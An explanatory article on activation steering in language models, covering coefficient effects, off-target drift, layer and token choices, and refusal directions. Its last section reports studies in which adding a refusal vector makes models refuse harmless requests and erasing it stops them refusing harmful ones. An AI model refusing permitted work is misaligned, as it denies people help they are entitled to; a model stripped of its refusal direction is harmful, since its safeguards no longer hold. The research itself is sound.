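As α grows, the steered probability p_α(z) of a word changes at the rate

p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average M of all words, weighted by their steered probabilities. A word gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once its M is below it. The average itself climbs with α, because steering moves probability towards words with a high M. Most words therefore peak at the coefficient where the average passes their own M. Only the words with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest fall throughout.

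Suppose the next word in an answer about closets can be "shirts", "jars" or "oven", with M values of 0, 2 and 3.

| α | "shirts" | "jars" | "oven" | Both cooking words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

"Jars" peaks at about α = 1.75, where the average M reaches 2, and "oven" replaces it at higher α. Strong steering therefore narrows the vocabulary even within the target concept.

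In the simplified model, the probability of a word outside the target concept always peaks at a lower coefficient than that of a word inside it. Many outside words peak at a negative coefficient, so any positive steering makes them less likely. But weak steering can also promote words that belong neither to the prompt nor to the concept. If the negative examples include clothes but not astronomy, "shirts" has a negative M and "planet" has an M of 0. The average M in an answer about closets starts below 0, so "planet" gains probability until the average reaches 0. Some drift at low coefficients may therefore have no visible connection to the target concept.

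### The target concept's S-curve

The last column of the table climbs steeply and then levels off near 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability F of the target concept's words always rises with α, and they write it in the form

log(F / (1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

Here r is the concept's log-odds without steering, which depends on the prompt. The function ν(α) starts at 0, and its slope is the average M of the target words minus the average M of all other words. This slope varies a little because steering also shifts probability towards the words with the highest M within each group, so F follows a logistic S-curve only approximately.

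The S-shape alone is a weak prediction, since a suitable ν can turn this formula into any curve between 0 and 1. The stronger predictions are that the slope is always positive and never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest M. In the simplified model, the target concept therefore can't jump suddenly or fade as α rises.

In real models the steered concept can fade, as the Eiffel Tower did once the text broke into fragments. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this with a decay factor that stays close to 1 for small coefficients and shrinks when steering pushes activations outside their normal region. As the coefficient grows, the log-odds of the steered preference therefore rise roughly linearly at first, then bend or collapse.

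The theory also predicts that the probability of a concept tends to zero as α grows if its words have neither the highest nor the lowest M. The paper's proof gives this limit, although its commentary says the probability returns to its unsteered value. When the prompt's subject is such a concept, the result is topic hijacking: an answer about closets would eventually stop mentioning closets.

### Why even weak steering has a cost

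To measure overall damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. For small α, steering raises it by approximately

½ · α² · Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next words, weighted by their unsteered probabilities and averaged over all contexts. The variance appears because only differences in M matter. Adding the same amount to every logit would change nothing.

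The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model's loss is already at its minimum, where the slope is zero. A small push makes some of the correct next words more probable and others less, and the effects on the loss cancel to first order. The squared term remains, and it cannot be negative. Any vector that changes relative probabilities therefore raises the average loss, however small α is, though halving α cuts the increase to about a quarter.

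If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and M values of −1 and +1, the mean of M is −0.8 and the mean of its square is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The next table compares the formula with the exact increase, in nats (natural-log units).

| α | Formula | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 18 | 15.7 |

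At α = 0.1 the formula is nearly exact, but at α = 1 it underestimates the loss by more than a third. The formula uses only the starting variance, 0.36, but at α = 1 steering has made the two words almost equally probable, which raises the variance to 0.99. At much larger coefficients, the second word takes nearly all the probability, the variance falls towards zero, and the loss grows linearly with α.

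The formula also predicts the same drift in both directions, although steering towards the improbable word causes more drift than steering away from it (0.29 against 0.11). On an unrelated prompt the target concept's words start out improbable, so the formula will often underestimate the drift from steering towards them.

Steering can noticeably change word probabilities while barely increasing the loss. At α = 0.1, the probability of the less likely word rises by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.12, but the loss grows by only 0.0019 nats. This is because individual probabilities change in proportion to α, while the average loss changes with the square of α. This would explain how side effects on manner can grow steadily at coefficients where scores on standard quality tests hardly change.

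### Damage and drift have different starting slopes

Steering is guaranteed to raise cross-entropy only if the model is perfectly trained. In a real model, the initial slope of the cross-entropy equals the average M under the model's predictions minus the average M in the text. If the text contains more happy words than the model predicts, steering slightly towards joy lowers the cross-entropy.

If drift is measured as the KL divergence from the unsteered model, its slope at α = 0 is zero, because the divergence is zero there and can never be negative. This is true whether or not the model is good. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the second-order term for vectors added just before the output matrix. It is half the variance of the change in the logits, the same form as in the cross-entropy formula. They warn that the approximation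 holds only when the added vector is small, and that for larger vectors the true divergence may be higher or lower.

The squared law also holds for vectors added at earlier layers, where the size of the divergence depends on the vector's direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this dependence in *FishBack* to compute, for each context, the direction that should change a concept with the least overall disturbance. They tested it on verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs", and measured the KL divergence over all words outside the concept. On Llama-3-8B, for the same change in the concept, a difference-of-means vector caused a median 2.2 times as much off-target divergence as the computed direction. However, the computed direction caused less divergence in only 69% of cases. Two vectors can therefore be equally effective on the target and differ in drift, so a coefficient chosen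 for one vector is a poor guide for another.

### When the vector outweighs the prompt

The simplified model has no normalisation, so its loss keeps growing as α increases. Real transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, which leads to a different limit. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, the later layers' contribution R(α) to the final stream h + αv + R(α) has a ceiling, because each of those layers reads a rescaled copy of its input. As α grows, αv therefore becomes much larger than both of the other terms. The final rescaling removes its length and keeps its direction, and the logits approach

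LN(v) · Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation and W the output matrix. The prompt has dropped out of the formula. A question about closets and a question about soup get the same probabilities for the next word.

In the earlier example, the activation has length 20 and the orthogonal vector v has length 1. If we ignore R(α), the steered activation is 63 degrees from the direction of v at α = 10, 6 degrees at α = 200, and about half a degree at α = 2000. The proof doesn't give the coefficient at which a particular model stops depending on the prompt.

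If the program also steers every generated token, the model has the same next-token distribution at each position. A model that always picks the most probable token would then repeat a single token, as Llama did with "E", while random sampling would produce the words the vector makes most likely, in random order.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recorded some of these words among the ten most probable tokens at α = 200. For joy they include "happiness" and "laughter", and for mathematics "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Some are less expected, such as "religious" for optimism and "truth" for lying. Extreme steering may therefore help show what else a vector contains, although the later layers could give the vector different effects at ordinary strengths.

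The cross-entropy levels off in this limit because the output has stopped changing, not because the model has recovered. The model makes the same predictions whatever the text is, and a larger coefficient can't make them depend on it any less.

### Tests on eleven models

The models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, which the team trained, to Qwen3-8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The team steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, sycophancy and medicine, mostly at a middle layer.

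| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most words rise, then fall | Next-token probabilities after fixed prompts | Common across models and concepts |
| The target concept follows an S-curve | 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength, labelled by a judge | Held more often than not |
| Loss is U-shaped around zero, then levels off | Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text | Held in all models |

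Most words in the first test behaved as predicted. However, the team plotted only the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200, which leaves out words whose probability peaks at a smaller α and then drops to almost nothing. The plots for positive α therefore can't show whether weak steering promotes unrelated words such as "planet". The theory was also less accurate at predicting which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens had the most extreme M values when the team steered the last layer, but generally not when it steered a middle layer.

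The S-curve had the most exceptions. Over some ranges of α, punctuation marks such as a dash became the most probable token, and the concept disappeared from the completions before returning. Easily recognised concepts such as joy gave cleaner curves than lying did. Curves were less regular for Llama 2 than for other models, and steering at early layers also made them more erratic. Some of the dips occurred because the judge had classified gloomy words as evil.

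Sampled completions are also a less sensitive measure than the probability in the theorem. If the probability of a concept's words rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, it has increased tenfold, but 384 short completions would probably show no change.

The cross-entropy results fit best, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell as the team steered harder towards evil. These tests mainly compare the shapes of curves, so they don't establish that the variance of M predicts how steeply the loss rises in a real model. An operator would need that prediction to calculate a safe coefficient instead of measuring one. A curve that looks U-shaped on a graph could also still have a small initial slope.

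### Earlier reports of quadratic loss

Two papers from 2024 had already described parts of this pattern. In one, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues steered versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and measured perplexity on 128 held-out samples. The logarithm of perplexity is cross-entropy, so it can be compared directly with the later theory. Based on their observations, they assumed without deriving it that log perplexity grows with α² and that the effect on the concept follows a tanh function, another S-curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain both and limit the quadratic law to small coefficients.

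*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) assumes that on questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, the push from a steering vector acts like random noise on the logits of the likely answers. If the noise raises one wrong answer's logit by x and lowers another's by x, it multiplies their odds by e^x and e^(−x). These factors average about 1 + x²/2, so the wrong answers gain on average, and the gain grows with the square of the push.

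From this they derived an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer. In simplified form, with P₀ as the unsteered probability and r as the coefficient, it is

P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + kr²))

With P₀ = 0.9 and k = 0.125, which is within the fitted range, the limit falls to 0.89 at r = 1, 0.83 at r = 2.5 and 0.40 at r = 10. The limit may fail on some questions. If ten candidate answers carry most of the probability, the theorem guarantees only an 80% chance that the limit holds.

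Wolf and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 13B on MMLU subjects such as international law and medical genetics, using vectors for harmfulness and racism. The probability of the correct answer peaked near zero steering and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the steered behaviour with a moderate loss on the unrelated questions. At first, the target effect grows linearly with the coefficient while the damage grows with its square, so weak steering gives the most target effect relative to damage. But exam questions measure only whether the model still gets the right answer, and the tone of a written reply could change at much lower coefficients.

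### Choosing a coefficient under a quality budget

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing α in two steps:

1. Find the largest coefficient before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens hold most of the probability or that the output no longer depends on the prompt.
2. Below that coefficient, choose the value with the strongest presence of the concept that keeps the damage within a budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

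In the second step, an operator still has to test several coefficients, though over a narrower range, because the measured curves for the concept's probability have dips. If the probability rose smoothly, the operator could select the largest coefficient within the budget.

Von Rütte and colleagues used an early form of such a budget, a perplexity below 10. Among their best settings, the largest permitted coefficient ranged from 4 for creativity in Llama 2 Chat to 128 for compliance in Mistral 7B, so no single coefficient was generally safe. A fixed ceiling also allows some models a larger increase than others. A model with an unsteered perplexity of 5 can almost double it, while one that starts at 9 can rise by less than 1.

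For small coefficients, the quadratic approximation implies that the largest coefficient that keeps the loss within a limit B is roughly √(2B/Var(M)). In the two-word example, a limit of 0.02 nats gives α = 0.33. The exact loss at that coefficient is 0.024 nats, so even this small coefficient exceeds the limit by a fifth.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead uses an upper bound on the KL divergence to find the largest coefficient that keeps the divergence within a fixed limit. This is safer than using an estimate, but the bound can be far above the actual divergence. It is a polynomial in the coefficient whose lowest-order term is quadratic, and that term equals a quarter of the sum of the squared logit changes over the whole vocabulary. If steering moves each of 100,000 logits by 0.1, some up and some down, the quadratic term is 250 nats. The variance of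 the logit changes is at most 0.01, so the quadratic estimate of the actual divergence is at most 0.005 nats.

All of these budgets can miss large off-target drift on a few prompts if the operator applies them to an average. Suppose steering raises the loss by 0.001 nats on 95 of 100 prompts and by 1 nat on the other five. The average increase is about 0.05 nats, which looks harmless, but in those five answers the typical correct word has lost almost two thirds of its probability.

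The same happens with concept presence. In the earlier example, cooking words had a combined probability of 0.05 in an answer about closets. With a second unrelated prompt, "jars" and "oven" each start out 100 times less likely than in that example.

| α | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
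| 3 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

At α = 2, the cooking vector dominates the output on the first prompt and hardly changes it on the second, although the average of 0.46 looks moderate. An operator could guard against such uneven effects by limiting the damage on the worst-affected few per cent of prompts, and by setting separate limits for related and unrelated prompts.

No single coefficient can suit every prompt. Under the theory, each word peaks at a different α in different contexts, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the coefficient to the prompt. On an unrelated prompt, the best coefficient is zero, since the operator wants no trace of the concept there. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses a gate that weakens steering, or switches it off, when a prompt's activation has little support in the examples used to build the vector.

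## Does it matter which layer and which tokens are steered?

Steering requires choosing a layer and a set of token positions, as well as a vector and a coefficient. The layer and positions both change how strongly a given coefficient acts, so a fair comparison of drift has to account for these differences in strength.

### The same coefficient at different depths

In most transformers, residual stream activations grow in length with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length changes their direction less at later layers. Suppose a typical activation has length 20 at layer 10 and 60 at layer 25, and v has length 1 and is orthogonal to both. With α = 10, steering turns the activation by 27 degrees at layer 10 but only 9 degrees at layer 25. An experiment that used α = 10 at both layers might find less drift at layer 25 only because the steering vector was smaller relative to the activation there.

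Researchers can remove this difference by scaling the vector to the layer's typical activation length n:

h′ = h + c · n · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and c is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length. With c = 0.5, the program adds a vector of length 10 at layer 10 and length 30 at layer 25, which turns the activation by 27 degrees in both cases. Dividing by ‖v‖ matters because the length of a difference of means also varies between layers.

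Vectors of the same length relative to the activation can still have different effects at different layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, added random vectors 1% as long as the activation and divided the resulting change in the logits by the vector's length. On arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, this sensitivity fell from 1038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1469 at layer 25, the last. A residual stream that lengthens with depth would produce such a fall, because each unit of vector length becomes smaller relative to the activation. But the final jump makes depth alone a poor guide to how much a vector will change the logits.

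### Where the output can read a concept

To predict the layers at which a difference-of-means vector works, Billa used two measures of whether a concept is readable at a layer. For the first, A_lin, Billa applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers, and measured the share of prompts for which the most probable token was the right answer. The second, A_mlp, is the same share after a small trained network has corrected the activation. If A_mlp is high and A_lin is low, the concept is present at that layer, but in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode.

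All the prompts had one-token answers, such as the next word in "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For sequences like this in Gemma-2-2B, A_mlp was above 0.9 at layer 5, while A_lin stayed at zero until layer 18. In all five task types, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

Steering worked better at layers with higher A_lin. For each task, Billa chose one answer, such as "November", and built a vector from the difference between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Adding the vector to the other prompts raised the probability of the chosen answer, and the size of the increase correlated with A_lin across layers at 0.72 to 0.87. The correlation is partly due to both quantities increasing with depth. After controlling for depth, it was 0.51 over all five tasks.

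Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's highest A_lin at any layer predicted its largest ΔP even better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The prediction was easier because many of these concepts were unreadable at every layer and could hardly be steered. Among the more readable concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

In one demonstration, Billa added a London-to-Paris vector to Gemma-2-2B at layer 22, and the model's completion placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". Adding the vector at layer 13 did not change the completion. Steering at middle layers has worked in other cases. The Eiffel Tower feature worked at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, and Billa's own refusal vector worked from the middle of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct upwards. The Paris vector's length was also just what the difference of means produced, so a longer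 vector might have had some effect at layer 13.

### Collateral for each unit of gain

Billa also measured drift, as the KL divergence that steering caused on 50 unrelated prompts. Dividing ΔP by this divergence gives an efficiency score, which was higher at the layer with the best A_lin than at the middle layer in all five tasks. This does not mean that drift was lower there. For arithmetic, dividing ΔP by the efficiency recovers the divergence:

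| Layer | ΔP | Efficiency | Implied KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (middle) | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.06 |
| 23 (best A_lin) | 0.239 | 0.837 | 0.29 |

The later layer had more than four times the collateral but about 40 times the gain. In the other four tasks, ΔP at the middle layer rounds to zero, so the divergence there can't be recovered this way. The comparison also covers only two layers per task, so it doesn't show which layer had the lowest collateral.

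At equal gain, the later layer would probably still cause less drift. When the coefficient is small, divergence grows with its square. If a tenth of the vector at layer 23 were enough to match the tiny gain at layer 13, divergence at layer 23 would fall about a hundredfold, from 0.29 to 0.003, compared with 0.06 at layer 13.

For the same reason, the efficiency score is misleading when vectors differ in strength. Halving a small push halves the gain but quarters the divergence, so the efficiency doubles. A vector that barely works can therefore score higher than a much stronger one. In a separate comparison of concepts, a vector for odd and even numbers raised its target's probability by only 0.006 but had an efficiency of 3.4, while the arithmetic vector raised its target's probability by 0.118 and had an efficiency of 1.9.

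More readable concepts tended to give more gain for a given amount of drift. Across concepts, this efficiency correlated with the highest A_lin, the measure of readability, at 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. The drift, measured as divergence, depended almost entirely on the vector's length, with a correlation of 0.96 in Gemma-2-2B. Both correlations compare concepts, not layers. Divergence measures changes in word probabilities, so it can't show whether a written answer would mention the concept.

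### Early layers promote less related words

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the words promoted by steering were less often related to the target concept at early layers than at middle or late ones. Billa's results suggest a reason. At very large coefficients, the output approaches what the output matrix produces when applied directly to the steering vector, and at early layers the concept is not yet in a form that the matrix can decode. At ordinary coefficients, later layers can still convert the vector into a more decodable form.

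The evidence comes mainly from steering with very large coefficients. For these, the team chose which words to plot and did not count how many were related to the concept.

If the pattern also holds at ordinary strengths, the layer affects the kind of drift as well as its size. Adding a cooking vector at an early layer might put words into an answer about closets that fit neither closets nor cooking, and a judge looking for cooking would miss them. At a late layer, the vector acts more like a constant shift in the logits and directly promotes "oven" in answers about both closets and soup. Steering at late layers is more efficient, but it doesn't limit the effect to relevant prompts any better.

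It is still unknown which layer causes the least drift in written answers. A fair test would first set the coefficient for each layer so that steering has an equal effect on related prompts at every layer. It would then use those coefficients to compare how much steering at each layer changes whole answers to unrelated prompts.

### What a steered token leaves behind

The choice of tokens matters because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a model processes a token, each attention head computes a key and a value from the token's activation and stores both. The keys determine how much weight later tokens give to each stored value. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains that steering a token changes both its key and its value. Steering therefore changes how much attention the token receives and what information it passes on. These changes remain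 in the stored keys and values above the steered layer after steering stops.

For a 20-token prompt and a head that attends equally to every stored position, the table shows how much of the steering vector the head reads on average, as a percentage of the vector's full strength. In the fading case, the strength at generation step t is 1/(1 + 0.5t)³ of its starting value.

| Tokens steered | After 20 generated tokens | After 180 generated tokens |
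|---|---|---|
| Every token | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt only | 50% | 10% |
| Generated tokens only | 50% | 90% |
| Last prompt token only | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Generated tokens, with fading strength | 4% | 0.8% |

Real attention heads attend unequally, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They also leave out the vector's direct effect on the next token's prediction, through the residual stream of the current token. Steering only the prompt has this direct effect on just the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the last prompt token. Steering every generated token has it on the rest of the answer, and on the first token only if the program also steers the last prompt token.

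Researchers have not settled on which tokens to steer. *CorrSteer* (2025) steers only generated tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) allows steering either generated tokens or all tokens, and some of its methods steer conditionally, skipping tokens that already look well aligned. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steering the worked examples in the prompt gave the best average accuracy on a multilingual maths benchmark, but the best position varied by language. That comparison measured performance on the target task, not drift.

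### Which positions break the text

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the strength at which steering begins to corrupt most answers. They took questions from AlpacaEval, steered towards 100 concepts with difference-of-means vectors, and limited answers to 32 tokens.

| Tokens steered | Breakdown strength, Gemma | Breakdown strength, Llama |
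|---|---|---|
| Every token | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

A single token should withstand much stronger steering than a whole prompt, because it makes up a small part of what later tokens attend to. Steering all the generated tokens was no more disruptive than steering one prompt token, which is more surprising. One possible reason is that the model can keep attending to the stored question, which was not steered. The short answers may also have ended before enough steered tokens had built up, so the breakdown strength could be lower for answers of several hundred tokens.

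These limits provide little evidence about off-target drift because they mark only where the text became corrupted. Most of the questions were presumably unrelated to the concepts, which included C/C++ syntax, so the answers could have been used to measure how concept bleed varies with position. But the judge counted any appearance of the concept as successful steering rather than as bleed. Steering fewer tokens may also require a larger coefficient for the same effect, which would offset some of the extra tolerance.

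### Steering only the start of the answer

Zhu and Zhu tested a method they call prefix steering, which applies an existing steering vector to only one or a few tokens, starting from the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control of full steering, while better preserving the model's general capabilities. The method also worked when the target behaviour was the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning, long after the steering had ended.

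They also proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. This makes it plausible that brief steering can act like an instruction. But the proof covers only one layer, holds the other activations fixed and uses a vector constructed for that particular context, so it doesn't guarantee the same effect for an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

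Brief steering should reduce concept bleed because it raises the concept's probability at fewer tokens. In an earlier example, a cooking vector raised the probability of "oven" at each token from 0.001 to about 0.02, so the word appeared in nearly nine out of ten 100-token answers instead of one in ten. If the program steers only the first five predictions, and the stored activations don't affect later ones, the word appears in 18% of answers.

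Brief steering would also make the concept rarer in answers to related prompts. It therefore suits behaviours that the opening words of an answer largely determine, such as refusing a request, better than topics that should come up wherever they are relevant. It is also only predicted to reduce bleed into unrelated prompts, because a test of general capabilities can miss a stray reference to cooking.

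### Letting the strength fade

A gentler option is to reduce the steering strength gradually. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) compared steering only the first generation step, steering every step at constant strength, and lowering the strength linearly to zero. The strength is lowered because text already written in the desired manner increasingly influences what follows, so constant steering may become needlessly disruptive.

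Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a faster fade on maths word problems. The coefficient at generation step t was

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where α is the starting coefficient, and ω and k set how fast it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, it falls from 400 to 119 at the next step, 50 at the one after and about 2 at step 10.

Steering Gemma-2-2B with an SAE feature linked to reasoning, at a constant coefficient of 600, made the model repeat "Since Since Since". A constant coefficient of 200 kept some accuracy but was still not ideal. In other runs the steering strength faded, with a higher k meaning a faster fade. The best scores with fading were 52.16% on GSM8K (k = 3) and 70.80% on SVAMP (k = 4), and slower fades (k = 1 or 2) did worse.

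These figures don't show how much fading itself helped. The constant-strength tests used the 2-billion-parameter model, but the two best scores match those Xie reports for the 9-billion-parameter model. Without steering, that larger model scored 22.37% and 64.70%. Xie's method also typically rescales each steered activation to its original length, which may prevent some damage at any strength.

Adding one word to the prompt worked nearly as well as the fading vector. With "to" at the end of the prompt, the larger model scored 51.55% on GSM8K and 68.30% on SVAMP. Sinii and colleagues had also found that a single word worked about as well as a last-layer vector. Both studies measured accuracy on maths problems, where encouraging step-by-step reasoning is useful, and neither tested unrelated prompts.

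If a fading vector acts like one added word, it should disturb an unrelated answer less than one applied at constant strength, but it would still affect the opening. For Gemma-2-2B, the equivalent word was "Since". An answer about tidying a closet that begins with "Since" has to start with a reason instead of a suggestion, however quickly the vector fades.

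## Why does adding a refusal direction make a model refuse harmless requests?

Operators add refusal vectors to make a model decline dangerous requests, but a vector added to every prompt may also make the model decline harmless ones, such as a request to explain how to tidy a closet. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. Many later studies build their refusal vectors in the same way, and some check that the vector works by testing whether it makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

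### The selection test rewards over-refusal

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, set out a lightly modified version of the 2024 procedure. They took 128 harmful prompts from four collections of adversarial requests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text, before the answer begins. At every layer and each of these template positions, they computed a difference of means:

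v = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. To choose among them, Cheng and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each kind. They measured P, the probability that the answer begins with a token that typically opens a refusal, such as "I", and converted it to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Each candidate received two scores:

- The bypass score is the log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts when the program subtracts the vector.
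- The induce score is the log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts when the program adds it.

They chose the candidate with the lowest value of σ(bypass) − σ(induce), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. This value approaches its minimum of −1 only if subtracting the vector makes the model almost never begin a refusal on harmful prompts, and adding it makes the model almost always begin one on harmless prompts. They also rejected every candidate with an induce score of zero or less, so the chosen vector had to make refusal of harmless prompts more likely than not. Adding this vector everywhere should therefore cause over-refusal.

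The procedure's one safeguard for harmless prompts is a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence from the unsteered model, but this limit applies only to erasing the direction. A vector can pass even if adding it makes the model refuse every harmless request.

The arithmetic of a difference of means also explains why a coefficient of 1 is enough. At the layer and position where the researchers measured the averages,

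μ_harmless + 1 · v = μ_harmful

Adding the vector v thus moves the average activation for harmless prompts exactly to the average for harmful ones. Individual prompts vary around these averages, and the program also adds v at positions where nobody measured it. Still, the later layers receive activations that resemble those of a harmful request along the direction of v.

### Neutral prompts and borderline prompts

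Adding a refusal direction with a coefficient of 1 made three models refuse nearly every harmless request. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on Alpaca instructions, and the share of refusals rose from 1% to 100% in Gemma 2 2B, from 0% to 97% in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 0.5% to 98.5% in Qwen 3 8B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A helpful answer may contain such a phrase, but the low rates without steering suggest that this is rare.

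Most Alpaca instructions are clearly neutral. Borderline prompts, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room or make a realistic prop knife for a play, are also harmless but resemble dangerous ones. XSTest is a common test set of borderline prompts, and PHTest and OR-Bench are two others. Goyal and Daumé measured two of the same models and found that they refuse many borderline prompts without any steering.

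| Prompts | Steering | Refused by Gemma 2 2B | Refused by Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (neutral) | None | 1% | 0% |
| PHTest (borderline) | None | 37% | 32% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset (borderline) | None | 65% | 36% |
| Alpaca (neutral) | Refusal vector, coefficient 1 | 100% | 97% |

As the coefficient rises, the model should therefore start refusing borderline prompts first. If steering adds the same constant to the log-odds of refusal for every prompt, a borderline prompt that starts at −1 will reach a 50% chance of refusal before a neutral prompt that starts at −6.

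| Added to the log-odds | Neutral prompt refused | Borderline prompt refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 88% |
| 8 | 88% | 99.9% |

With these invented numbers, an evaluator who tested only neutral prompts would find the weaker setting nearly harmless, although the model refuses most borderline requests at that setting. The rates that Cheng and colleagues report correspond to the bottom row. They come from a single coefficient, so they don't show how strong the vector has to be before the model starts refusing neutral prompts.

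A control experiment suggests that a refusal vector can make a model refuse more harmful prompts without making it refuse neutral ones. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, first weakened refusal by steering two models towards a compliant persona, then added a refusal direction at one or two late layers. This raised refusals of harmful prompts from 2% to between 43% and 66% in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layers, and from 32% to about 70% in Qwen2.5 7B. Neither model refused any of 50 neutral questions, such as one about the capital of France.

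But the compliant vector was active throughout and may have prevented refusals that the refusal direction would otherwise have caused. The refusal direction was also too weak to restore Llama's original refusal rate of 97%. Zhong and Li warn that the effect of adding the refusal direction depends on the layer, and they tested whether adding it at their earlier injection layer could make the model refuse benign prompts.

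### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

Steering could make a model refuse a harmless request by making it represent the request as dangerous, or by directly promoting the words of a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that harmfulness and refusal are different directions in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

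The first clue was that leaving out the template tokens after the user's text reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The model has already processed the whole request before it reaches these tokens, so they must contribute something to refusal other than information about what the user wants.

Zhao and colleagues then compared activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last template token. At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused and of harmless prompts that it answered. They used these averages to classify the model's mistakes, by calculating

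s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

A positive s means a prompt's activation h lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. For harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, s was mostly negative at the end of the user's text and positive at the end of the template. For harmful prompts that the model wrongly answered, the pattern was reversed. The activation at the end of the user's text therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the activation at the end of the template mainly whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the refusal pattern appeared only in the later layers. These results are averages over prompts, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may overlap.

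A causal test used a harmfulness direction built from the earlier position and a refusal direction built from the later one. Adding either to a harmless prompt could make the model refuse. A follow-up test appended a question to the prompt, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and steered the model again.

| Direction added to a harmless prompt | Response to the request | Typical reply about harm |
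|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", whereas a direction that merely promoted refusal should have made "No" more likely. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical way to begin a refusal. The model may still have represented the prompt as harmless, or the vector may have promoted the word "No" regardless of the question. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that a model steered towards refusal still judges the request correctly.

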